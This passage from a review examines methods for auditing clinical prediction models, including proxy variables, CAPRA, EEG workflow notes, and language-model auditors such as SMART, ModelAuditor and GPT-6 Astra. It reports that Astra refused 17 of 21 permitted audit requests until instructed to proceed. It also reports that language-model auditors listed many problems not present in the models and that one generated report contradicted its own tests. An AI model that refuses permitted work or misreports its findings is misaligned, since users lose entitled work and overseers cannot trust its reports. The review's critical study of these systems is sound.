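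There is better evidence that representations lose small details. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, made tiny changes to X-rays and tested whether a simple classifier could detect them from a network's summary of the whole image. For five networks, including BiomedCLIP, the classifier did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52. It was almost perfect when it used only the network's numbers for the altered part of the image. The change was therefore present in those numbers but lost in the summary of the whole image. Clusters built on such summaries could miss a subgroup defined by a small nodule.

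Frequency profiles are unlikely to solve that problem, because they also average over the whole image. Shrinking ChestX-ray14 images from 1,024 to 224 pixels high also removes fine detail, leaving only about the lowest fifth of the original frequencies in each direction. Profiles are better suited to differences that affect an entire image, such as blur, noise or a scanner's processing.

The profiles are hand-designed features, so using them is a return to manual feature engineering in that sense. People chose to measure frequencies, average over directions, ignore overall strength and shrink the images, and each choice determines which differences the search can detect. For example, when the researchers replaced correlation with ordinary distance, the clusters separated good from poor performance only slightly better than random groups did. But the formula is designed once and applies to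 every X-ray, whereas a variable such as "chest drain present" needs a label for each image. The drawback is that the resulting groups have no clinical name. Auditors could use a collection such as ReXGradient-160K, which records the manufacturer of each scanner, to check whether the frequency clusters correspond to particular machines.

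## Supplying audit variables that the record lacks

The deterioration audit could describe failing subgroups only by using its 91 chosen variables, and several clusters of chest X-rays had no clear description. The characteristic behind a failure may be missing from the record. An auditor can sometimes supply it afterwards by using a related variable as a stand-in, predicting it from the image or extracting it from written notes. All three methods put some patients in the wrong group, which changes the performance gap that the audit measures.

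### How a stand-in shrinks a gap

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 20,000 patients. The model is wrong for 30% of the 1,000 patients who have a certain condition and for 10% of the other 19,000. The record doesn't show who has the condition, but it contains a related diagnosis code, which appears for 40% of patients with the condition and 5% of the others.

| | With the condition | Without it | Total | Errors | Error rate |
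|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 215 | 15.9% |
| Code absent | 600 | 18,050 | 18,650 | 1,985 | 10.6% |

The true gap of 20 points appears as 5.3 points because 70.4% of patients with the code do not have the condition and 3.2% of those without the code do. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that the gap shrinks by at most its true size times the sum of these two shares. Here the reduction equals that maximum, 20 × (0.704 + 0.032) = 14.7 points.

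In this example, detecting a gap about a quarter of the size takes about seven times as many patients. It would take 14 times as many if nothing else changed, but fewer are needed because the code marks more patients than have the condition and the errors vary less among the patients it marks.

Data from more patients would not restore the size of the gap. If each error counts as a loss of 1, SliceFinder's effect size is 0.52 for the condition and 0.16 for the code, so a search with a cut-off of 0.4 would report the condition but discard the code.

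Diagnosis codes can hide most of a gap in model performance. In Guo and colleagues' Stanford data, even if every adult with a code for anemia had it, so would 69% of those without one. A 20-point gap between adults with and without anemia would then appear as a gap of about 6 points between coded and uncoded adults. An auditor could build a better variable from the series of blood results, but would have to choose a hemoglobin threshold and use only tests taken before the prediction.

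An auditor who knows how often the code is wrong can reverse the calculation and recover the 20-point gap. Finding out how often it is wrong needs a sample of patients whom someone has checked for the condition. The correction also assumes that the code's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose instead that doctors mostly code the obvious cases, and that the model is wrong for 15% of coded patients with the condition and 40% of uncoded ones. The model is still wrong for 30% of all patients with the condition, but the measured gap falls to 0.5 points, and the correction would raise it only to 2 points.

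Zhu and colleagues use COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, to show that a proxy for a missing variable can be misleading. When they guessed race from surnames, a disparity of more than 0.10 appeared as 0.02, and random forests looked fairer than decision trees when they were less fair. Their remedy uses three proxies and estimates each one's error rates from how often they agree, without any true labels. The proxies must make independent errors, which is doubtful in a hospital, where a code, a prescription and a note may all reflect the same doctor's judgement.

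Some audits use a patient's neighbourhood as a stand-in for social data missing from the record. *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients* (2025) adds eight social characteristics of each patient's census tract, although a poor patient may live in a rich tract. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), a study from outside medicine, finds that audits using inferred race estimate mixtures of the effects for different groups. It recommends treating such results as a diagnostic aid instead of a definitive measure of discrimination.

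### Predicting characteristics from the image

*Beyond Metadata* introduces CAPRA, a method for auditing image models when most patients have no metadata. It works as follows:

1. People list the characteristics to audit, such as age band, sex, camera or image quality. A network learns to predict each one from the image.
2. The program calibrates these predictions on a small set of patients whose characteristics are known.
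3. It gives each prediction a reliability score, from 0 when every option is equally likely to 1 when the prediction is certain.
4. It compares the diagnostic model's performance across the predicted groups, leaving out very small ones. Characteristics get more weight if the networks predict them well and performance differs widely between their groups.

The calibration step first softens overconfident probabilities, then blends them with the rates observed in the labelled set. For example, a network might assign a 90% probability to a photograph being of poor quality, and softening might reduce this to 80%. If only 60% of the labelled photographs that the network classified as poor were actually poor, an equal blend gives 70%. A 70% prediction between two options has a reliability score of only 0.12, so this photograph would get little weight.

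The researchers tested CAPRA on photographs of the back of the eye, skin lesions and chest X-rays. They hid the metadata during training, then compared the predicted groups with the recorded ones:

| | Eyes | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recorded groups | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Gap between recorded groups (points) | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Gap between predicted groups (points) | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |

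CAPRA understated the gap for skin lesions and greatly overstated the gaps for eyes and chests. Random mistakes in grouping patients can't explain an overstated gap, because mixing the groups makes their error rates more alike. The networks may tend to put in the wrong group the same patients whom the diagnostic model gets wrong, for instance because the image is blurred. Two clustering methods gave estimates further from the recorded gap for eyes and chests, but slightly closer for skin.

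The largest gaps in balanced accuracy were 18.2 points between age bands for eye images and 50.3 points between parts of the body for skin lesions. A group needed only 20 images to be included in these comparisons. The skin model chooses among seven diagnoses, so in a group that small, its accuracy on some of them could depend on one or two images.

CAPRA needed little labelled metadata. On eye photographs, most of the improvement in calibration came as the labelled share rose from 2% to 5%. Even 5% may be too little for rare groups. If 500 of 10,000 images were labelled, a characteristic that affects 2% of patients would appear in about ten of them.

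The researchers also used the predicted groups to retrain diagnostic models with five existing methods. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, but balanced accuracy fell in four. The one drop in worst-group accuracy occurred on chest X-rays with DFR, a method that retrains only a model's final layer. Adding CAPRA to DFR cut worst-group accuracy there from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. DFR without CAPRA had the best results of any version on those images.

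### Using notes that staff already write

CAPRA can supply only characteristics that leave some trace in the image, but staff may already have written down others. At Stanford's adult and children's hospitals, technicians and trainees mark notable events on each EEG before a specialist writes the report. *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes* (Saab, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used these notes to audit a model that detects the start of a seizure in one-minute EEG clips.

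Two EEG readers reviewed the 1,000 most common notes and agreed on 26 attributes, including spikes, slowing and movement. The team then wrote a simple text pattern for each attribute. For example, any note containing "slow" counted as slowing, and a note that was only "x" counted as an unknown abnormality. With these patterns, a program could label 68,920 hours of recordings, more than four million clips.

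The model's false-positive rate was 0.27 on clips with abnormalities other than seizures, compared with 0.08 overall. The overall figure is hard to reconcile with the stated method. Seizures began in about 3% of the expert-labelled clips, and the team set the threshold so that the model would flag the same share. A model that flags about 3% of clips cannot raise false alarms on 8% of the seizure-free ones, so the overall figure probably comes from a different threshold or set of clips.

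Saab and colleagues then trained a new version to recognise all 26 attributes instead of seizures alone. The AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.915 overall, and from 0.829 to 0.912 at the children's hospital. The false-positive rate fell to 0.02 overall and fell eight points to about 0.19 on abnormal clips, but the gap between these two rates narrowed only from 19 points to about 17.

The notes have weaknesses as audit variables. They mark only the minute in which an event begins, so if slowing lasts ten minutes, nine of the ten clips may count as free of it. Staff also tend to mark doubtful events, because a specialist will check them later. The published patterns do not handle negation, so a note such as "no spikes" would count as spikes.

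### Extracting variables with language models

A language model can interpret a whole sentence, so it can handle negation and unusual wording better than a fixed pattern. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BenchX*, used one to help assemble an audit of 12 models that detect pancreatic tumours on CT scans. The language model extracted age, sex, race and contrast phase (when the scan was taken relative to an injection of dye) from the reports of 85,355 scans. They instructed it to quote the supporting words and infer nothing that the report did not state. The program then extracted the values again, and a person reviewed any mismatch.

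Chen and colleagues judged the remaining errors acceptable for a collection of this size. Missing information was a bigger problem. Race was unknown for 64.5% of scans and contrast phase for 34.3%, and the audit excluded these scans from the relevant comparisons.

The new variables also divided the patients into groups too small to evaluate. Chen and colleagues report that most of the leading models had near-zero sensitivity for Black and Pacific Islander patients, and they call the racial disparities "severe and systemic". In the collection they used as evidence, however, every model's sensitivity was 0% or 50% for Black patients and 0% or 100% for Pacific Islander patients. Together with the other published scores, this implies that there were two tumours among the Black patients and one among the Pacific Islander patients. In another collection, the best model overall detected 55% of tumours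 in Black patients and 43% in white patients. The finding that leading models fail completely on patients under 20 also appears to rest on two tumours.

The results for contrast phase are firmer. At one site, the same model detected 71% of tumours on scans from the venous phase, when the dye has reached the veins, but only 14% on scans without dye. These published percentages are consistent with 20 of 28 tumours and 5 of 36. Tumours are harder for anyone to see without dye, so the difficulty of the images explains part of this gap.

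### Social circumstances that notes leave out

Coded records rarely cover debt, housing or transport. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, a language model found at least one social characteristic for 95.8% of patients, compared with 2.8% for diagnosis codes. Finding one characteristic is a weak test, since the 13 categories included tobacco, alcohol and marital status. The model was less accurate on income, housing and education.

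Current models do well at extracting a patient's social circumstances from passages that mention them. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, compared hand-written rules with OpenAI's GPT models on 226 short passages. The rules were correct in 96% of what they extracted but found only 68% of what was there. Combining them with GPT raised the share found to 90%, with 93% of extractions correct. But keyword rules had selected the passages, so the test could not count circumstances described in words that those rules did not cover.

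Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, ran a harder test. They applied an extraction program built on a clinical language model to a year of notes for 414 patients in Florida. The program had scored above 0.90 on a benchmark of annotated notes. This time the researchers compared its output with what the patients themselves reported in a confidential survey:

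| | Patients reporting it | Patients flagged from notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial hardship | 177 | 58 | 29 |
| Regular drinking | 60 | 199 | 33 |
| Lack of transport | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable housing | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug use | 15 | 44 | 0 |

Sensitivity was 16% or lower in eight of the nine areas studied, so an audit based on these variables would miss at least 84% of the affected patients in those eight areas. Half of the patients flagged for financial hardship reported it, but so did 42% of those not flagged. If a model's error rate were 20 percentage points higher for patients in hardship, the audit would show a gap of only about 1.7 points between flagged and unflagged patients.

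A better language model might not help much. The researchers reviewed 60 cases the program missed and found only four clear failures of extraction. In some others, the note and the survey disagreed, as when the record listed "Drug use: No" but the patient had reported using drugs. For 20 of the 60, the linked note was too short to judge.

The confidential survey is also an imperfect measure of financial hardship. The hospital's questionnaire had asked the same 414 patients about financial hardship, and 249 reported it. Of those 249, 40% also reported it in the confidential survey, compared with 47% of the patients who had not reported it to the hospital. The questions differed, and people may answer differently when their doctor can see the reply.

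*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) notes that a language model's uncertainty may show that an imaging report was hard to interpret without showing whether the extracted finding agrees with what doctors later observed. Auditors also need to know whether extraction works equally well for different patient groups, because uneven errors could create or hide a gap between them. Wang, Guo and colleagues found broadly similar agreement across race, sex and age, though several areas had few true cases. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* could not make this comparison because the data controllers did not allow documents to be linked to patient identifiers.

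### Judging whether a new variable is worth collecting

Each of these methods needs someone to name the missing characteristic first. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, start instead from how a model behaves on each patient while it is learning. They save the model at several stages of training and note the probability *p* that each version gives to the patient's true outcome. They then average *p* over the stages, and also average *p*(1 − *p*), a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50%. Three invented patients show how the grouping works:

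| Patient | *p* at four stages | Average *p* | Uncertainty | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.10 | Easy |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Hard |

The model soon makes a confident, correct prediction for patient A and a confident, wrong one for patient C. Its prediction for patient B remains uncertain throughout training. An earlier method, Data Maps, identifies ambiguous patients by how much their predictions change during training, so it would not label patient B ambiguous.

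On four medical datasets, models scored between 0.58 and 0.74 on Ambiguous patients and between 0.83 and 0.97 on everyone else. Ambiguous patients tended to have similar recorded characteristics but different outcomes. Retraining with more weight on the worst-performing group improved the Ambiguous score by less than 0.01 on three of the four datasets. Adding more patients could increase the share who were Ambiguous, because it produced more patients with similar records but different outcomes.

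A new variable can separate patients who look identical in the record but differ in risk. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and half of them die. The best available prediction for each is a 50% risk of death, and the uncertainty is 0.25. If a new blood test divides them into 50 patients with a 90% risk and 50 with a 10% risk, the uncertainty falls to 0.09. If the risk is 50% whatever the test shows, the uncertainty stays at 0.25. A hospital could measure the variable in a sample of patients, retrain the model and see whether uncertainty falls before paying to collect the variable for everyone.

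Seedat and colleagues tried this on records of seriously ill adults in hospital, adding variables one at a time in order of how strongly each correlated with the outcome. The share of Ambiguous patients fell, with marked drops when they added important variables, whereas the Data Maps results barely changed. The test was somewhat circular, because variables that correlate strongly with an outcome should make it easier to predict.

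The published rule classes patients as Easy or Hard only if their uncertainty is below the median, so at least half should always be Ambiguous. But the paper reports several datasets in which 59% to 70% of patients were Easy, so the experiments must have used a different cut-off. If an auditor recalculates the median after adding each variable, the Ambiguous share can never fall below half, however useful the variable is. Keeping the cut-off calculated before any variables were added avoids this problem.

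Outcomes can also be uncertain without the model having failed. A search based on log loss would single out predictions about uncertain outcomes even if they were perfectly calibrated. A variable can matter to an audit without making outcomes more predictable. For example, knowing that an X-ray came from a faulty scanner may not help predict whether the patient is ill, but it could explain why the model was wrong.

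The Hard group may be more useful for finding such failures. Seedat and colleagues attribute these cases to chance, such as a very sick patient who survives, but wrong labels or an unrecorded condition could produce the same pattern. Data-IQ does not identify which characteristics put a patient in a group, and its developers advise having experts examine the results. It can flag only the Ambiguous group among new patients, because separating Easy from Hard requires knowing the outcome.

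## Tests of language models as auditors

Language models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so they might help explain what the patients flagged by Data-IQ have in common. Researchers first used language models to suggest where a clinical model might fail, and have more recently used them to carry out whole audits.

### Proposing likely failures: SMART testing

SliceFinder would search a column of eye colours as readily as a column of ages. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, introduced SMART testing, in which a language model uses the names of the variables to propose a short list of subgroups, and the data then test each one:

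1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the names and values of the variables, and a summary of the training cases that the audited model got right and wrong. It proposes subgroups on which the model is likely to do worse, with a reason for each.
2. The program turns each proposal into a condition. For "elderly patients", it picks the age cut-off that gives the largest difference in accuracy between the two sides.
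3. It tests whether accuracy in the subgroup differs significantly from overall accuracy, and drops the proposals that fail.
4. GPT-4 writes a report that summarises all the tests, including those of the dropped proposals.

The paper gives these examples from a healthcare dataset:

| Proposed subgroup | Condition | Difference in accuracy | p-value | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | Age 72 or over | 19.4 points | Below 0.001 | Yes |
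| Patients with several other illnesses | Two or more | 2.7 points | 0.90 | No |
| Patients managed conservatively | Recorded treatment | 20.0 points | Below 0.001 | Yes |

Testing only a few subgroups allows a less strict significance threshold. With five proposals, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.01, while an exhaustive search requires a far lower one. However, the program runs more than five tests, because it tries many cut-offs before settling on one. Rauba and colleagues guarded against this in their main comparison by remeasuring the chosen subgroups on separate patients.

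In that comparison, on UK prostate-cancer records, the model's accuracy on the first subgroup that SMART returned differed from its accuracy on other patients by 37 points. The difference was 26 points for SliceLine and 1 point for SliceFinder. In a simulation, the researchers replaced some predictions with random ones in up to three of five subgroups. When one subgroup was affected, SMART's miss rate was 0% and SliceLine's was 25%. When three were affected, the rates were 38% and 70%.

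The design of both tests favoured SMART. The first comparison scored methods by the difference in accuracy, which SMART chooses its cut-offs to maximise, whereas SliceFinder looks for a high loss. The score also ignores the direction of the difference, so finding a subgroup on which the model does unusually well would count as a success. The simulated data had only five variables (gender, race, age, income and education), which almost anyone would think to check.

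The researchers also generated random data on loan defaults, with irrelevant variables such as rainfall. Most of the other methods returned 20 subgroups, the maximum allowed, while SMART returned none. SMART can avoid these false alarms without examining any predictions, because it first has the language model judge whether the variables could plausibly relate to the outcome, and stops if they could not. The same step could hide a real failure. For example, a bed number looks irrelevant to a patient's prognosis, but it might identify a bed with a faulty monitor.

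SMART depends heavily on informative variable names. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "feature_4", GPT-4 could only guess what each variable was, and the subgroups it proposed had smaller performance gaps. Someone therefore has to build and name the variables before the language model can help.

The final reports also need checking. In a sample report on prostate-cancer records, the tests found no significant difference in performance for patients with more than two other illnesses (p = 0.94) or for patients whose Gleason score (a grade of how aggressive the cancer looks) was recorded as 4 (p = 0.14). The report's table correctly marks both proposals as unsupported, but its recommendations warn of worse performance in both groups. The published figures indicate that the model was about nine points more accurate than average for the Gleason group.

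Other systems use language models in a similar way. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads captions or radiology reports and proposes what the misclassified images have in common, so the method needs text that people have already written. *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* (2026) describes language models that recommend which fairness measures and patient characteristics to audit. It scores the recommendations by their similarity to an expert's statement, but this similarity doesn't show whether following the recommendations would uncover a failure.

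### Simulating new conditions: ModelAuditor

To test how well a model performs on dim photographs, an auditor needs either a record of which photographs are dim or a program that can darken them. Kuhn and Buettner (2025) took the second approach in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*. Their system, ModelAuditor, tests imaging models under simulated conditions.

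The user supplies a trained model and a sample of labelled images, then answers questions about the task, the equipment, the lighting and the patients. Two copies of a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debate which performance measures to use and then which changes to simulate from a catalogue of 22, including blur, rotation and image compression. The program applies the chosen changes to a tenth of the images by default, and the language model explains the results. An audit took five to ten minutes on a laptop and cost about 50 cents.

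The researchers first audited a prize-winning melanoma model, telling ModelAuditor that rural clinics would use the model with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness cut the model's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, which means that it missed 53% of melanomas instead of 41%. ModelAuditor's plain-language warning, that the model would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, therefore understated the danger.

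On a separate collection of less carefully framed photographs, the melanoma model's AUROC fell by more than 15%. This fits the audit's warnings about lighting and framing. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so the drop does not show how much either factor mattered.

Kuhn and Buettner then retrained models on images altered in the ways that ModelAuditor recommended, and tested them on images from other hospitals or clinics. They did this for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin lesions. In their summary, they report that retraining recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost at the new sites, but elsewhere in the paper they write that it recovered most of the loss. For tissue slides, the AUROC had fallen by 7% on average, so recovering 15% of that loss would raise it by about one point.

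The recommended changes did better than AutoAugment, a generic set of image alterations designed for everyday photographs, which made the skin-lesion models worse. The study did not compare the recommended changes with a specialist's choices, which might well have included brightness and zoom. ModelAuditor chose the same performance measures as the experts every time, but its instructions came from the same guideline that the experts used as a checklist.

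Simulation can test the effect of a characteristic that nobody has recorded, but only if a program can imitate it. A program can darken a photograph, for example, but it cannot change which disease the patient has. For this reason, Kuhn and Buettner advise hospitals to keep monitoring their models.

### A blinded test on stroke models

The most thorough test of a language model as an auditor dates from November 2026. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models trained on data from real patients and checked whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find them.

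The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model on the earlier patients: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which adds together fitted curves for single variables and terms for some pairs of variables), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They trained each kind once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency at six months. All eight models had an AUROC of about 0.79 in later patients.

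The test used 8 clean models and 24 flawed ones, made by copying each clean model three times and planting one flaw in each copy. Each flaw changed the predicted log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted risk p. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%, and one of 20% to 8%.

| Planted flaw | Example | Runs in which Astra found it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lowered by 1 in a subgroup defined by two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
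| Effect of an established risk factor reversed | Older patients get a lower predicted risk of death | 21 of 24 |
| Log-odds raised or lowered by 1 above a cut-off | Predicted risk jumps when systolic blood pressure exceeds 159 | 24 of 24 |

Astra could only write code that sent invented patients to a model and returned the predictions. It had no access to the real patients, their outcomes or the models' inner workings. Its instructions were to explain what the model computed and to list the model's problems and any relationships a doctor would not expect. They did not mention planted flaws. Astra audited each model three times, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

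The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each clinical model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% interval runs from 80% to 99%. The only flaw it missed was the smallest of the eight reversals, in a model that gave stroke patients with visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) a lower risk of death instead of a higher one.

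Auditing a model by querying it avoids the shortage of patients that limits other audits. One of the reversals concerned unconscious patients and changed the predictions for only about 120 people, or 1% of the training data. Astra found it in all three runs because it could invent as many unconscious patients as it needed and the model's predictions for them contained no sampling error.

Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional program to search for the flaws using queries alone, and it found all 24. The comparison is uneven, because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the program a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and design its own search. Still, a hospital that already knows which kinds of flaw it is worried about may not need a language model to find them.

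### How many reported problems were real

Astra reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089. Under a rule set in advance, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, or about six percentage points for a patient at 50% risk. For a reported reversal, the factor's average effect had to be negative. Of the 1,089 reports checked, 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail.

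They then looked at what had gone wrong:

| Type of report | Checkable | Passed | Real, but small or limited to some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
| Reversed direction | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 491 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something the model really did. Most of the reports were about gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which build their predictions out of steps and so contain many small ones. A more worrying result, in the final column, is that 15% of all checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

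The share not found varied widely by type of report, from 9% for steps to 33% for subgroups and 55% for reversed directions. Planted flaws account for most of the subgroups and reversals that passed. Among the other reports, at most 10 of 31 subgroups and at most 1 of 92 reversals passed. Astra was therefore very good at finding a large flaw, but most of its other claims about subgroups were wrong or trivial.

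Astra found the planted flaw in 69 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. That ranking would be useful to a hospital only if it already knew its model had a serious flaw, which it would not. On the clean models, Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs, and in 11 of those 21 the first problem listed was not in the model at all. Astra also made more reports per run on clean models than on flawed ones (an average of 17, compared with 10), so a longer list did not indicate that a model was flawed.

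Astra's explanations of the models were accurate but too long for a doctor to take in at a glance. It summarised each model as a formula, and the median formula had 128 terms. These formulas explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a 42-term formula that an analyst fitted.

### What access to the weights adds

Companies that sell clinical models may not want to reveal the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. *Computation, not weight access*, a companion study by Liu and Yang (2026), tested whether an auditor needs them. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks of between 105 and 38,401 weights. They planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so Astra could not guess the relationship from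 medical knowledge.

When Astra had a calculator that ran its code, it recovered the relationship in all 27 runs where it also had the weights and in all 12 where it could only request predictions. Its estimates of the relationship's strength were about equally accurate in both cases. When Liu and Yang instead pasted the weights into the prompt and removed the calculator, Astra could read networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457.

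The study also included an audit to find a subgroup on which a network performed poorly. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. This imitates records from a place where families take dying patients home and nobody records the death. A second network, trained on accurate records, served as a control.

| Auditor | Found the subgroup | False alarm on the control |
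|---|---|---|
| Astra with calculator and weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Astra with calculator and predictions only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Astra with weights but no calculator | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Program: exhaustive search | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Program: regression tree | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

With the calculator, Astra identified almost exactly the right patients. The exhaustive search took less than a second but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, so its subgroup only partly overlapped with the true one. Two weaker OpenAI models made the same mistake, and a third weaker model missed the subgroup.

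These results suggest that a hospital could audit a purchased model without seeing its weights, as long as the seller allows enough queries. But the networks were small and the data simulated, with only three runs in each condition. The stroke study offers limited support from real data, since access to the weights barely changed how well Astra's formulas matched the study's two clean neural networks.

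### Odd behaviour is different from measured under-performance

Most of the audits in earlier sections compared a model's predictions with what happened to patients. Astra had no outcomes, so the standard for subgroups was the model's own additive pattern, in which each characteristic adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Liu and Yang's check fits this pattern to the model's predictions and measures how far the subgroup's predictions depart from it. The standard for reversed directions was medical knowledge.

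A departure from the additive pattern can be correct. Suppose two symptoms each raise the risk of death from 10% to 20%, but both come from the same injury, so patients with both symptoms are at no greater risk than patients with one.

| | True risk | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First symptom only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second symptom only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
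| Both symptoms | 20% | 20% | 36% |

Model 2 is perfectly additive, because each symptom adds 0.81 to the log-odds. It would pass the audit, although it greatly overestimates the risk for patients with both symptoms. Model 1 predicts every patient's risk correctly, but its prediction for patients with both symptoms is 0.81 below the additive pattern, more than three times the threshold of 0.25. An auditor would therefore report that it underestimates their risk. If a developer then raised that prediction to match the additive pattern, Model 1 would become Model 2.

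The additive standard also misses errors that affect everyone with a single characteristic. If a model underestimates risk by the same amount on the log-odds scale for all patients with sepsis, the error looks like a smaller effect of sepsis, and the predictions still fit the additive pattern. An auditor could use medical knowledge to detect the error only if it were large enough to make sepsis look harmless. Liu and Yang's test did not cover this kind of failure because all of their planted subgroups had two or three conditions. However, AFISP's list for the deterioration model included sepsis on its own.

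Under the basic instructions in the companion study, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, arguing among other things that nobody can identify a distorted prediction without saying what the undistorted one would be. Liu and Yang accept that the objections were mathematically correct. The refusals stopped after they added an instruction to choose the most defensible option and continue. With the calculator, Astra then chose an additive pattern as its standard for undistorted predictions.

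Comparing predictions with outcomes can also mislead, because the recorded outcomes may be wrong. Recorded deaths among the women farmers were even further below the truth than the network's predictions were, so a conventional audit would probably have concluded that the network overestimated their risk. Astra correctly reported that the predictions were lower than the women's other characteristics implied, but it could not have known why. The network would look the same if older women farmers really did survive more often, and only someone familiar with how the deaths were recorded could tell whether they did or whether deaths were missing from the records.

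In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to apply four written rules for deciding which radiotherapy requests need a physicist's attention. Because the rules defined the right answer, any departure from them was an error. Claude Opus 5.5, reading only the weights and the rules, identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It did worse on five healthy networks. It cleared two, cleared a third only tentatively when pressed for an answer, raised a false alarm on the fourth, and reached no verdict on the fifth.

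When the rules are exact, however, an ordinary program can do the checking. Nusrat and Nusrat separated every flawed network from every healthy one in under a second by comparing the networks' decisions with the rules on about 400,000 invented requests. The comparison still measured agreement with the protocol rather than patient outcomes.

Language models can also help measure performance directly. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), for instance, they help monitor a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain.

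The two approaches could be combined by checking each reported subgroup against patients' outcomes, which the stroke data would have allowed. The smallest planted subgroup made up 6% of the training patients, and a similar share of the 7,578 later patients with a known outcome would be about 450 people. If half of them died or became dependent and the model predicted 27%, the gap of 23 points would be about ten standard errors. A departure of 0.25 would produce a gap of about six points, or between two and three standard errors. Rarer subgroups would often have too few patients for this check.

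Liu and Yang also used those outcomes to test whether the unexpected relationships that Astra found in the clean models were true of patients. Of 601 such relationships, 11% held in the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Astra had described the models accurately, but much of what it described was noise that they had learned. Screening the relationships on the training data raised the share that held to 33%, close to the 30% for a simple regression search.

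### The human work left over

The stroke audit began with 25 variables that doctors had recorded in a standard way for a trial. Liu and Yang had then coded and named these variables and explained them in the prompt. Some of the codes were easy to misread. For example, the variable for a visible infarct (dead brain tissue) on a CT scan is 0 if the scan showed none or if the patient never had a scan. An auditor who did not know this could mistake the effect of going without a scan for the effect of a normal scan. Hospital records contain many more variables, and someone would have to write similar definitions for all of them.

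Astra depended on names less than SMART did. In the companion study it recovered relationships involving laboratory values that had no medical meaning, because it could measure how the predictions changed. It would still need a variable's name and coding to judge whether an effect contradicted medical knowledge. It also could not query a model about a characteristic the model did not use, so if a model does not use income or insurance, querying it cannot show whether it fails for poorer patients.

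People also decided what would count as a problem. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it defined three kinds of problem to report, the same three that Liu and Yang had planted. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show what Astra would find without those definitions. For example, a model that underestimated everyone's risk equally would not fit any of the three.

Finally, someone has to check the reports. A program can do much of this with little effort by sending more queries to the model, but people have to set its thresholds. Liu and Yang's preset threshold rejected far more reports than they had expected. Their program also needed a list of established risk factors to judge whether an effect ran in the wrong direction. It could not judge 43 of Astra's reports because they concerned factors not on the list, so a hospital would have to ask a doctor to check such reports.

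## Deployed models and what the evidence means for auditing them

Liu and Yang built their stroke models for an experiment, and Subbaswamy and colleagues audited an imitation of a hospital's deterioration model. Once staff use a model on current patients, they apply it to cases its developers never tested, and its alerts can change what doctors do. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, is a well-studied example of a deployed model.

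### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

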